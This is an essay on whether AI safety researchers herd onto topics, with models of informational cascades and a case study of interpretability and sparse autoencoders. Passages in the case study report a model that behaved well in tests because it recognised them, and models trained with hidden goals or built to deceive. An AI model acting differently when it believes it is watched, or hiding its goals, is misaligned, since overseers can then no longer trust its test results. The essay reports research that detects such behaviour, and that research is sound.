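Rarefaction reduces every year to the size of the smallest one, so including 2019 would leave only nine papers per year, too few to show much. It also measures the variety in a fixed number of papers, not the total amount of work. If a topic keeps 1% of the tracker's papers while the yearly total rises from 101 to 999, it goes from one paper to ten, which may be enough to sustain a research community.

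### How AI safety has changed

The mix of topics in AI safety has clearly changed. Adversarial robustness was the tracker's largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. But a change in which topic is largest doesn't by itself make the field more or less concentrated.

The compilers also report that dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring, and scheming and deception grew essentially from zero. One small topic could easily be absent from one early year by chance. Scheming and deception makes up 1.5% of all the tracker's papers, so a random sample of 48, the total for 2022, would include no papers on it about half the time. But chance would be a poor explanation if all three topics were absent from the 114 papers before 2023, because a random sample of that size would include none of the three less than once in 1,000 times.

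The compilers don't report a yearly index that would show whether safety research has become more concentrated, but their pooled counts set a lower limit on its average yearly concentration. This is because combining years can only make a field look more diverse or leave it unchanged. For example, if every paper were on robustness one year and on interpretability the next, with equal numbers of papers, each year would have an HHI of 1 but the two together would have an HHI of 0.5. The average of the tracker's yearly HHIs, weighted by papers, must therefore be at least 0.164. This suggests that a typical recent year has no more than about six effective topics, though it doesn't show whether that number is rising or falling.

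The tracker's public data would allow a fairer comparison. It has 105 papers from 2020 to 2022 and 101 from 2023, so an analyst could treat those first three years as one period and draw 101 papers from that period and from each later year. Sampling variation would still make the results imprecise. If the true effective number in 2023 were about six, sampling variation alone would give a 95% range of roughly 5 to 8, so only a large change since then would be detectable.

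Other sources cover a longer period but count different things. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts events in the field's history. The share about foundations and strategy falls from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while the share about technical safety rises to about 60%. But "technical safety" includes most of the tracker's topics, so its growth doesn't show that researchers converged on a few technical problems.

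What counts as safety research has also changed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as safety research and became a standard way to build AI products. *A genealogy of AI safety* estimates that arXiv papers on RLHF rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, more than twice as many as all the safety papers the tracker counted that year. A corpus that excludes most of this work may show safety researchers shifting to other topics, while one that includes it may show them concentrating on alignment training. Anyone comparing years therefore has to decide whether a method still counts as safety research after the wider AI field has adopted it.

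## Telling herding from healthy consolidation

Even a reliable yearly index for AI safety would not explain why researchers chose their topics. In a simple model from economics, a good collective choice and a bad one can produce the same index value.

### How sensible choices can add up to a mistake

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who choose one after another and can see what earlier people chose, but not why. Suppose researchers are choosing between topics A and B, which seem equally promising at the start, although A is better. Each researcher runs a private pilot study, which points to the better topic 70% of the time.

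1. The first researcher follows her pilot.
2. The second can work out the first pilot's result from the first choice. If his own pilot agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced and he tosses a coin.
3. If the first two chose the same topic, the third chooses it too, whatever her pilot shows. Suppose they both chose B and her pilot favours A. By Bayes' rule, B still has a 57% chance of being the better topic.
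4. The fourth researcher learns nothing from the third choice, because the third would have made it anyway. He is therefore in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

In an informational cascade, people do best to copy earlier choices regardless of their own information. If the first two researchers choose different topics, their choices cancel out and the third chooses as if going first.

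The chance that the first two both choose A is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × ½ = 0.595. The chance that they both choose B is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × ½ = 0.195. If they split, the process restarts, so the chance that the field ends up on the worse topic is 0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 25%. A researcher who relied only on a single pilot would be wrong 30% of the time, so a hundred researchers choosing in sequence do barely better than one. If pilots were right 90% of the time, about 6% of fields would still settle on the worse topic.

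With 100 researchers, a cascade that starts immediately puts everyone on one topic, for an HHI of 1. If one split comes first, 99 researchers end up on one topic and one on the other, for an HHI of 0.98. The popular topic is about three times as likely to be A as B no matter how many splits come first, so in this model the HHI gives no information about whether the field chose well.

Healthy consolidation can look the same as herding. If the researchers published their pilots, later researchers could count the results instead of guessing them from earlier researchers' choices of topic. The majority of 11 pilots would be right 92% of the time, and the majority of 100 more than 99.99% of the time. This field would also end up almost entirely on one topic, but because the combined results gave good reason to choose it.

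A cascade on the better topic still involves herding. About 30% of the researchers in it have overridden pilots that pointed to the other topic, and they were lucky that the first two researchers chose well. In a cascade on the worse topic, about 70% have overridden their pilots.

The model doesn't fit AI safety research exactly, because researchers see each other's results as well as their choices. This should make prolonged mistakes rarer, although failed pilot studies often stay private. The model also assumes that a topic's value doesn't depend on how many people work on it. If later papers on a topic are worth less, some researchers will move to the other topic even when they think it is less promising, but if sharing a topic makes everyone more productive, they have an extra reason to stay.

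### When a field should concentrate

Researchers who share a topic can share datasets, software and trained models. They can also compare their results directly, which allowed medical researchers to work out when the aprotinin trials had settled a question. Some projects need a critical mass of people before they produce anything. And people who already know each other waste less time. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an independent researcher vetting applicants for a new team told Transformer that choosing someone he knew was "just so much easier".

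These benefits could also keep a research field on a worse method because all the software supports it. Bikhchandani and colleagues give a similar example, the Betamax video system, which they describe as a better technology that lost because people gain from using what others use. A field stuck in this way wouldn't be herding, since nobody has to ignore their own evidence, but it wouldn't be consolidating healthily either.

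The philosopher Philip Kitcher made the classic case for spreading effort in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), arguing that a community may do best if some members pursue a method that everyone considers less promising. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten researchers can choose between method A, which has a 60% chance of being workable, and method B, which has a 40% chance. If a method is workable, each researcher using it has a 20% chance of making it succeed.

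| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that A succeeds | Chance that B succeeds | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 54% | 0% | 54% |
| 7 | 3 | 47% | 20% | 58% |
| 5 | 5 | 40% | 27% | 56% |
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 36% | 36% |

The best division puts seven of the ten researchers on method A and three on method B, because any researcher beyond the seventh would add less to A than to B. This division is still fairly concentrated, with an HHI of 0.58. But if every researcher chose the method more likely to work, all ten would choose A.

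Kitcher pointed out that ambition can correct this. If the researchers on a successful method share the credit equally, each of the seven on A can expect 6.8% of the credit for a success, and each of the three on B can expect 6.5%. Anyone who switched would expect less, so the best division is also stable. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens similarly argued that the custom of giving credit to whoever discovers something first encourages researchers to divide themselves usefully among projects, since society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing.

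Spreading effort across methods makes sense only if each additional researcher on a method adds less than the one before. If a method needed eight people just to build its tools, dividing the ten researchers into seven and three would achieve nothing, and all ten should work on A. The methods also have to be different enough that they don't fail for the same reason. For credit to produce the right division, researchers need to know roughly how many others are working on each method, and unusual work has to be worth the risk.

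UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) describes a study of which chemicals biomedical researchers chose to investigate together. The researchers were six times more likely to repeat a known connection than to establish a new one. Published papers with new connections received more citations on average, but according to the study, this did not make up for the greater risk of failure. Career caution can therefore also explain concentration, even among people who have decided for themselves which topic is best.

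### When sharing results too quickly can hurt

Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) gives a reason to be cautious about the cascade model's suggestion that researchers should share their results as widely as possible. In his simulations, scientists chose between two methods, saw how well the methods worked for themselves and their contacts, and then used whichever seemed better. Densely connected communities settled sooner but were more likely to settle on the worse method.

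A simplified example shows why. Suppose an established method works half the time and a new one works 60% of the time, but nobody knows this yet. Three teams each test the new method five times and drop it unless it works in more than half of the tests they know about. If they pool all 15 tests, there is a 21% chance that bad luck makes all three drop it, after which nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If each team sees only its own tests, that chance is 3%.

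Keeping results separate can also keep a worse method in use. If the new method works only 40% of the time, the chance that at least one team continues with it is 68%, compared with 21% if they pool their tests. The benefit depends on the methods being hard to tell apart. If the new one worked 90% of the time, 15 pooled tests would almost never mislead anyone. Zollman found that stubborn researchers can preserve variety too, but a field whose members are both stubborn and poorly connected may take far too long to agree.

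The two models give different advice because they differ in how people learn. In the cascade model, everyone gets a pilot result whatever they later choose, so sharing results can only add information. In Zollman's model, people learn about a method only while someone still uses it, so a group that agrees too soon stops learning about the methods it abandoned. AI safety probably involves some of both kinds of learning. Many researchers can run a small pilot on several topics, but someone has to run a three-year programme to find out what it would achieve.

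Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, offer some experimental support for Zollman's result. They ran 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists tried to solve statistical modelling problems, and groups with less efficient communication networks consistently found better solutions. But the participants adopted only solutions better than their own, whereas a researcher may accept a worse result for a while to explore a new idea. Evans, in *A crowded frontier*, argues that the rapid circulation of advances has had a similar effect on science as a whole, leading scientists to crowd the same frontier instead of exploring more broadly.

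### Do newcomers follow evidence or popularity?

If a field has consolidated for good reasons, people should join a topic after it produces strong results, but if they are herding, they should join after others do, even when the results are weak. An analyst could count the newcomers to each topic every year and check whether the topic's results or its popularity in the previous year better predicts that number. This requires dated papers, a record of who is new to a topic, and a measure of how strong its results were, which is the hardest of the three to get.

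Popularity seems to matter in biomedicine. *The clinical trials puzzle* modelled how researchers choose proteins as targets for drugs. The model matched the real number of drugs per target only if it assumed that researchers preferred targets others had already tested. On average, just 21 new targets entered testing each year, while one protein was the target of 175 drugs, 17% of the total.

That doesn't prove herding, because a popular protein may be popular for good reasons, and newcomers may have had no evidence of their own to override. He and Zhang (2009), in *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge*, found signs in three decades of yeast research that scientists tended to study important subjects earlier, but also preferred familiar subjects to new ones, which slowed innovation.

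Researchers may also stay close to existing work because they don't know about more distant work. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* (Rodriguez-Esteban, 2022) found that two known facts were much less likely to lead to a new discovery if the papers reporting them were far apart in the citation network. A pattern like this could be mistaken for herding even if nobody was copying anyone.

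Researchers can also crowd suddenly into a topic because of a single piece of evidence. In December 2015, two teams at the Large Hadron Collider announced a possible sign of a new particle. By the end of the year, just over two weeks later, 123 preprints citing one of the teams had appeared, according to *Why Is Biomedical Research So Conservative?* in Nautilus. The physicists were responding to a public result, so a test based only on whether researchers entered the topic after evidence appeared would count this as healthy. But the evidence was weak, and most such signals do not survive further scrutiny, so the test also has to account for the strength of the evidence.

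A funder could run a cleaner test, because applicants choose their topics before they know what others have proposed. If the funder announced the winning topics and then invited new applications before any of the projects had results, a shift towards those topics couldn't be a response to new findings. Applicants might still have shifted because they had learned what the funder likes, so someone would have to ask them why they chose their topics.

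### Do people leave after negative results?

Researchers who chose a topic because of evidence should reconsider when the evidence changes. To test this, an analyst would list important negative results and count how many of the people who had recently published on each affected topic were still working on it two years later. Researchers on similar topics without a setback would serve as a comparison, since people often change topics anyway.

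The cascade model predicts that a herd will change topic more readily than a healthy field. A cascade rests on very little information, so a little new information can end it. In the example above, one published pilot favouring the other topic would be enough to make later researchers use their own pilots again, and two would make the other topic look better overall. A field that had published 100 pilots, 70 of them in favour of its topic, would need 41 more against it before the other topic looked better.

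A mass departure after one small setback is therefore a sign of herding, and slow departures may mean that the original case was strong. But people who stay for the shared tools, for their careers or to avoid disapproval also leave slowly. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that this kind of conformity becomes more robust the longer it lasts. To tell herding from healthy consolidation, someone has to judge how strong the negative evidence is and then compare that with how many people leave.

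The test is even harder to apply when nobody publishes negative results, because researchers will seem to have nothing to react to. Some researchers also have good reasons to stay with a topic after a real failure, especially if they think they can fix the method.

### Do supporting results come from independent groups?

Ten papers that support a method are less convincing if the same people wrote them all. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) tested whether this kind of overlap affects how often findings replicate. The study took 51,292 claims, from 3,363 articles, that a drug increases or decreases the activity of a particular gene in human tissue. It compared them with data from LINCS L1000, a programme that used robots to test thousands of drugs on human cells. A claim counted as replicated if the L1000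 data showed an effect in the same direction.

Guessing would produce a match about half the time. Among effects that held across different experimental conditions, claims from a single paper matched 60% of the time, 19% more often than chance. Claims with very strong support, averaging about seven papers, matched 45.5% more often than chance.

Danchev and colleagues then took the 2,493 claims that had support from several papers and an effect that held across conditions. For each claim, they measured how independent the papers were:

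independence = 1 − (sum of the overlaps between all pairs of papers / number of pairs)

The overlap between two papers' authors is the number of authors they share divided by the total number of different authors across the two. If two of three papers have an overlap of 0.5 and the third shares no authors with either, independence is 1 − 0.5/3 = 0.83. The same measure was calculated for methods and for references. Each community's centralisation was measured by the Gini coefficient of the number of papers per author. The table compares the highest and lowest values of each measure in the sample.

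| Measure, taken on its own | Odds ratio for replication | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Support in the literature | 23.2 | 9.1–59.3 |
| Independence of authors | 6.3 | 4.1–9.8 |
| Independence of methods | 6.3 | 3.4–11.5 |
| Independence of references | 5.5 | 2.6–11.8 |
| Centralisation | 0.36 | 0.27–0.48 |

In one model with all the measures, support and centralisation accounted for most of the effect of the others. A claim with wide support from a centralised community was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

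Two papers on the same claim also agreed more often if they shared an author (98.9% of the time) than if they didn't (88.9%). Some of that difference may be innocent, since a team will often reuse the same cells and doses. But agreement within a group is still weaker evidence than it appears.

The study is large, and it used robots to check the claims, which made the checking unusually impartial. But it can't show that centralisation caused the failures. Claims that few outsiders find plausible may tend to stay with the group that made them, in which case a centralised community is a warning sign rather than the cause. Danchev and colleagues also acknowledge that repeated collaborations are more productive, so breaking them up would sacrifice some of that productivity.

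Their results concern the number of independent groups behind a claim, not the number of topics in a field. For someone worried about herding in AI safety, a topic with hundreds of papers from dozens of independent teams should be less troubling than a topic with five papers in which the same few people at one laboratory confirm each other's findings. Transformer quotes a paper that criticizes research on scheming for coming mostly from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a tight-knit community.

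The same measures would work for AI safety papers. An analyst would need to group papers by the specific claim they support, then compare authors, methods and references within each group. Comparing authors can miss connections, because researchers who have never written a paper together may share a funder, mentor or office. AI safety also has no robot laboratory for testing which claims are right, so the measures could identify claims with fragile support but not false claims.

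### Does each paper add less than before?

If researchers stay on a topic while each new paper adds less than the last, they may be staying for reasons other than the topic's promise. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015), Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues tried to measure how much faster biomedical researchers could have made the same discoveries.

Rzhetsky and colleagues represented knowledge as a network in which two molecules are linked if they appear in the same article or patent. The articles dated from 1976 to 2010, according to Ball's *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*. Nautilus reports that there were more than two million of them, covering over 30,000 molecules. The researchers defined a research strategy by five settings, such as how strongly scientists prefer molecules that already have many links. They estimated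 the strategy that scientists had actually followed, then simulated thousands of others. They defined the most efficient strategy as the one that needed the fewest experiments to uncover a given share of the network.

Real researchers mostly studied well-known molecules and connections between close neighbours, and this preference grew stronger over time, whereas the efficient strategies became riskier as the field matured. Concentration was reasonable at first, because many experiments on the central molecules succeed in a new field. According to Rzhetsky and colleagues, concentration slows progress most in mature fields, where riskier and less redundant experiments would speed up discovery. Ball adds that publishing failed experiments would also help, since other researchers could avoid repeating them.

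This is closer than any topic index to a real standard for how research should be spread, but it is crude. As Ball points out, a paper that explains how a known drug works may be very valuable and add no link. The simulation also scores strategies by how well they find links known today, which are the ones cautious researchers found. It can't count what bolder researchers might have discovered, or how often they would have found nothing.

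Outside experts raised broader objections in Inside Science's *Is Science Getting Less Risky?* (2015). Daniele Fanelli, who studies research practices, noted that an observational study can't establish whether scientists became cautious because of policy or because caution made scientific sense. Telling a distorted field from a healthy one depends on that distinction, so the study doesn't settle the question even for biomedicine. The statistician John Ioannidis said step-by-step progress can sometimes be more important than disruptive innovation.

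For AI safety, an analyst might track how much each new paper improves on the best earlier defence, or how often papers report a combination of method and problem that nobody had tried. Returns usually fall as researchers solve the easier parts of a problem, even on the best topic in the field, so the analyst has to compare returns across topics as well as track the trend within one. Returns can also start low on a topic that needs new tools, then rise. Since most AI safety papers are recent, much of the field may still be at the stage where concentration is efficient.

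### Does the effort match what experts recommend?

Medicine has an outside standard for what researchers ought to study, because diseases cause measurable harm. A study described in Nautilus found that past allocations influenced the distribution of American biomedical resources far more than current health needs did. AI safety has no equivalent record of catastrophes, so the nearest substitute is expert opinion.

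An analyst could match the areas scored in *Expert Survey* to the topics in a map of researchers or funding, then look for areas with high scores and little effort, starting with dangerous-capability evaluations. The scores wouldn't show how much work each area should have.

A bigger problem is that the surveyed experts belong to the field they are judging. Transformer describes a community whose members often share funders, employers, friends and partners, and live mainly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, fund many of the programmes that train new researchers. (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving.) People with the same training and sources of information are likely to make the same mistakes.

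Adding more experts doesn't help much in that case. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*, the average opinion of *n* experts is only as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With 50 experts and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three. Nobody has measured the correlation among AI safety experts, and it probably varies by question.

Experts from outside the community would be less likely to share its mistakes, but they may know less about the problems, and they have their own biases. David Krueger, an AI professor, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment research as "very fringe". If surveyed then, those academics would have recommended closing most of the field.

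In a cascade, even honest and careful experts would endorse the wrong topic. Suppose all 100 researchers in the earlier example have settled on the worse topic. Those whose pilots supported it would give it an 88% chance of being the better one, and those whose pilots favored the other topic would still give it 57%. If surveyed, all 100 would say the worse topic was more promising. A match between expert priorities and actual effort is therefore weak evidence that the field has chosen well, though a mismatch is still worth investigating.

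Asking researchers what their own early experiments suggested, before they considered others' work, would be more informative. About 70% of the researchers in that cascade would report a pilot that favoured the other topic, compared with about 30% if the field had settled on the better one. Real answers would be less clear-cut, because people tend to remember their early results as supporting what they did next, and those who trusted a contrary result may have left the topic before being asked.

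## Interpretability research as a test case

Interpretability is a good topic on which to try the tests for herding. It is the largest topic in both counts of conference papers, and safety researchers have argued for years about whether it should be. In 2025, one of the field's leading teams also published evidence against a method it had helped develop.

To work out what a language model computes, interpretability researchers study its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces and the next layer uses. One number usually helps to represent many unrelated things, so reading the numbers singly explains little. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the activations in a more readable form. Its encoder turns a list of activations, *h*, into a longer list, *z*, in which most numbers are zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild *h* from *z*. Training minimises

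(distance between *h* and the rebuilt *h*)² + λ × (penalty for non-zero numbers in *z*)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Researchers hope that each number in *z*, called a latent, will stand for one recognisable concept.

### One large topic or several smaller ones?

The AI Safety Research Tracker treats interpretability as a single topic, with 657 papers (28% of the total). Arb Research's 2025 *Shallow Review* divides it into 14 agendas, with 202 listed outputs in total. Sparse coding, the agenda for SAEs and similar methods, has 44 outputs, more than any other agenda in the Review except red-teaming. Reverse engineering, which aims to recover a model's internal algorithm, has 33. Pragmatic interpretability, which applies simple tools to pressing safety problems, has three.

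The contrast between 77 outputs and three comes largely from labelling. The Review's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) page estimates that 30–60 full-time staff work on the agenda, and one of its three outputs is a December 2025 call for more such work. The page gives steering (changing a model's activations to change its behaviour) and probing (training a simple classifier on the activations) as typical tools, but other agendas use them too. Adding the outputs listed under activation engineering, concept monitoring and lie detection would raise the total from three to 40.

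The effective number of agendas within interpretability, calculated from the HHI, is about nine, so the single 28% block in the tracker may cover a fairly varied area. But many of these agendas assume that researchers can find meaningful concepts in activations, and an index that accounted for this shared assumption would give a lower number.

### Why newcomers choose interpretability

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made a well-known case against the field's emphasis on interpretability in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). Most of the post is about merit. Segerie argued that simpler methods would probably do whatever people wanted interpretability to do, and that using it to detect a deceptive model was far out of reach. But a section on junior researchers also gave evidence about how they choose:

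- In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at Arena, a training programme, were about interpretability.
- Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons.
- Interpretability was among the most competitive streams at MATS, a mentoring programme, and some rejected applicants lost motivation.

These figures show that interpretability attracts students, but not that students herd, because beginners often have no evidence of their own to override when they follow others. A hackathon also favours topics that can produce a result in a weekend, regardless of their value over five years. Segerie recalled going into interpretability to reuse a background in mathematics and machine learning, "without asking too many questions", which is choosing a topic for convenience rather than because others chose it. Segerie was also less confident that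 senior researchers were over-represented.

Other critics compare interpretability researchers to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Interpretability offers well-defined projects that outsiders recognise as real work, and it teaches skills that well-paid machine learning jobs require. Researchers who choose it for these reasons are not herding, because the reasons don't depend on what other researchers choose, but their choice is not evidence that interpretability is the best topic.

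A long-time critic came closer to alleging herding in a comment on DeepMind's later change of strategy. The critic blamed the approach's long dominance on a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability. Researchers who followed Olah despite their own doubts would have been herding, but the comment gives no examples of anyone who did.

Defenders accept much of this description and see it as a strength. They say people choose interpretability because they can make progress on it and quickly find out when they are wrong, whereas many other alignment problems are so poorly defined that they are miserable to work on. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied to Segerie that breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine in advance. Ngo thinks scientists should look for deep problems with rapid feedback. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability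 research*, Chris Potts grants that caution about over-investing may be reasonable, but says he would still want somebody to bet on interpretability.

Those are good reasons for some people to do interpretability research, but they don't justify any particular share of the field. Unforeseeable benefits could also come from other basic research, including agent foundations, a far smaller topic in the tracker. The argument from feedback is stronger because it distinguishes interpretability from competing topics. But it holds only if the feedback measures something that matters, and the feedback on sparse autoencoders often didn't.

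The timing offers weak evidence about why newcomers chose interpretability. The Arena projects came a few months before October 2023, when Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* drew wide attention to SAEs, so those students can't have been responding to that result, though later arrivals may have been. Segerie became more optimistic about interpretability after the post, mainly because of SAEs and related techniques, but stood by its view of the community's priorities. Evidence that made a prominent critic more optimistic could have done the same for newcomers who were judging for themselves.

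A proper yearly test could draw its papers from the tracker's public data and use their author lists to identify who was new. Nobody seems to have run one, and researchers would still have to judge how strong each year's results were.

### DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks*. Researchers using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had no list of a model's true concepts to check their results against, so the team compared SAEs with a standard method on a practical task with a clear right answer, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts.

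That method was a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations. The team trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, some with jailbreaks absent from the training data. The test prompts also included harmless ones that looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous question into capital letters. The team expected SAEs to do well on the unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

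The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using one SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 latents, it fitted the training data and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when they were given the SAE's reconstructed activations instead of the originals, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information.

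SAEs did help with one task, cleaning up the training data, by revealing that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in brackets. Smith and colleagues point out that this cleanup made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, since the linear probes might otherwise have learned those differences.

The team said that its probing results alone would not have justified a change of direction, but other projects had found similar weaknesses in probing, unlearning and steering. The team gave lower priority to basic SAE research and speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in the method. It still considered SAEs useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

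*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that comparing interpretability with simpler methods on practical tasks rewards whatever beats the benchmark, even if nobody understands the model any better. The objection has some force, since a linear probe can detect harmful intent without explaining how the model represents it. But DeepMind had expected SAEs to generalise better because they captured the model's concepts, so their failure also counts against that expectation.

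### What researchers did next

In the March report, DeepMind's team said it would move on to studying how training changes a model, models deliberately built to deceive, and models that reason before answering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) announced a broader shift from reverse engineering to pragmatic work.

The team also explained why the change had taken so long. They had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations with a given number of latents. That score improved, but in the first six months they learned little about whether SAEs could make models interpretable. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper at ICML 2026, shows that such scores can be misleading. In artificial data whose true features were known, three of four leading SAE designs accounted for about 71%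 of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

The wider field is harder to assess, because papers appear long after researchers choose their projects. A team that began an SAE project in January 2025 might submit it in September and present it the following spring. The 44 outputs on sparse coding in the 2025 Review therefore aren't evidence that researchers ignored DeepMind's report. Many of the projects must have started before the report, and some of the papers appeared before it.

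Dates can also mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and cites more than two dozen works dated 2026. One of these, by Lubana and colleagues, appears to be a paper that the interpretability company Goodfire lists under November 2025.

Papers from late 2026 are better evidence because researchers had had over a year and a half to react. New SAE designs were still appearing, including *ClasSAE* (2026), and *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) studied explanations built from SAE latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) examined how to evaluate the method. Smith and colleagues had asked for more work on evaluation and less on improving reconstruction scores.

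Research on SAEs clearly continued after the report, and some of it shifted towards testing. There seems to be no complete count of SAE papers through 2026, so we can't say with confidence whether their number rose or fell. A handful of papers is also too few to show how large the shift was.

SAE researchers did not leave the topic en masse after the report, which is some evidence against a fragile cascade. But they may have stayed because they shared tools, such as DeepMind's free collection of trained SAEs, or because they read the evidence differently, since the report said that some SAE work was still worthwhile. By March 2027, two years after the report, an analyst could measure how many of the people who published on SAEs in 2024 have stopped working on them.

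### How independent is the evidence?

Smith and colleagues cited *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) as one of the parallel projects that supported their decision. It found that simple methods could match several apparent advantages of SAEs. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recall that they "really wanted SAEs to win" but that promising results kept disappearing when they found a stronger method for comparison.

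Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both the paper and the DeepMind report. The two works have 11 different authors in total, so their overlap by Danchev and colleagues' measure is 2/11, or 0.18. This isn't high, but the two results are less independent than the word "parallel" suggests.

Less closely related evidence supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a benchmark that tests methods for making a model answer in a chosen language. A direction calculated directly from the activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for one calculated from SAE latents. The two methods used different layers of the model, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole difference. Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe studies in which SAEs helped with classification, and note that the advantage of SAEs depends partly on how good the competing method is.

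Nobody has applied the independence test to the positive claims, which matter more to the accusation that researchers are herding. The papers are public, so the obstacle is the work it would take.

### Results that defenders count as returns

Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is one of the clearest practical successes of interpretability research. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing tests, but only because it had become better at recognising tests. Interpretability researchers partly restored the tests' ability to detect misbehaviour by subtracting the activations associated with that recognition, which raised the rate to about 8%.

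The audit supports interpretability in general but not the large investment in SAEs, because simple steering worked and SAEs did no better. SAEs have a better record at finding things that nobody knew to look for. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others used SAEs to help uncover it. But an ordinary semantic search of the training data also worked well, so the exercise is weaker evidence for SAEs than it first seemed.

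Goodfire cites commercial and scientific results, including the use of SAEs to detect personal information at Rakuten and a proposed new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. These results suggest that the methods have uses outside safety research, though a biomarker doesn't make an AI system safer. Goodfire also sells interpretability, so its list is not an impartial measure of returns.

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* in Transformer Circuits, an online series on interpretability. The idea of a global workspace comes from neuroscience. According to the theory, the brain does most of its processing unconsciously, but a small part of its information becomes available to many processes at once, so a person can report it and reason with it.

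The researchers looked for something similar in Claude by measuring how strongly activations in each layer influenced the words the model might later produce, averaged over many contexts. They called the resulting set of representations the J-space. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in any layer, but it contains intermediate steps in the model's reasoning that never appear in its answers.

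The researchers then changed the contents of the J-space. While Claude was reading a Spanish passage, they replaced the representation of Spanish with that of French. When asked what language the passage was in, Claude answered "French", but it could still continue the passage in Spanish. Claude evidently needed the J-space for explicit reports but not for routine prediction. The J-space also has a use in safety. When the researchers gave Claude fabricated search results, the J-space contained words such as "fake" and "fraud" that Claude didn't necessarily say.

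In an *External commentary* invited by Anthropic (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache call the result an important step for interpretability, but they are not neutral judges because they helped develop the theory that inspired it. They also list differences from the brain. For example, the J-space can hold about 25 active concepts, while human working memory holds three or four items. Further analysis suggests, however, that the 25 may amount to about six coherent ideas.

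Neel Nanda's contribution matters more for the independence test. Nanda, who leads DeepMind's team, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. He works for a competitor and had already concluded that the most ambitious vision of interpretability was "probably dead", as Wiblin put it when introducing an interview with him.

The workspace paper is good evidence for Ngo's view that basic research can be useful in unexpected ways. It provides little evidence about herding, because researchers who follow each other into a topic can still produce a valuable paper by luck. It also doesn't show that the next paper on the topic will be as valuable. To show that the method improves monitoring, researchers would need to compare it with linear probes on the same tasks, as DeepMind did with SAEs.

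### Which tests point to herding?

Falling returns are easiest to see in the design of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), where reconstruction scores improved more than usefulness did. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues judged that it was much easier to have a large impact by studying reasoning models than by studying SAEs. Interpretability as a whole has no common measure of progress, so nobody can calculate its returns.

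Expert opinion suggests a mild mismatch. In *Expert Survey*, evaluations of dangerous capabilities took at least six of the ten most promising places, leaving at most four for interpretability and everything else. Nanda and colleagues also expect curiosity-driven research to be over-represented, because many researchers find it the most appealing. Their view deserves some weight because they are criticising their own specialty, but it also supports the strategy they had just adopted.

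| Test | Available data | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Do newcomers follow evidence or popularity? | Figures on students in 2023; no yearly count of newcomers | Weakly, popularity or convenience |
| Do people leave after negative results? | DeepMind's account; no count of who left or stayed | Consolidation at DeepMind; unclear elsewhere |
| Do supporting results come from independent groups? | Public papers that nobody has grouped by claim | Nothing yet, apart from one encouraging replication |
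| Does each paper add less than before? | Scores and practical tests for SAEs only | Crowding in SAE design, with or without herding |
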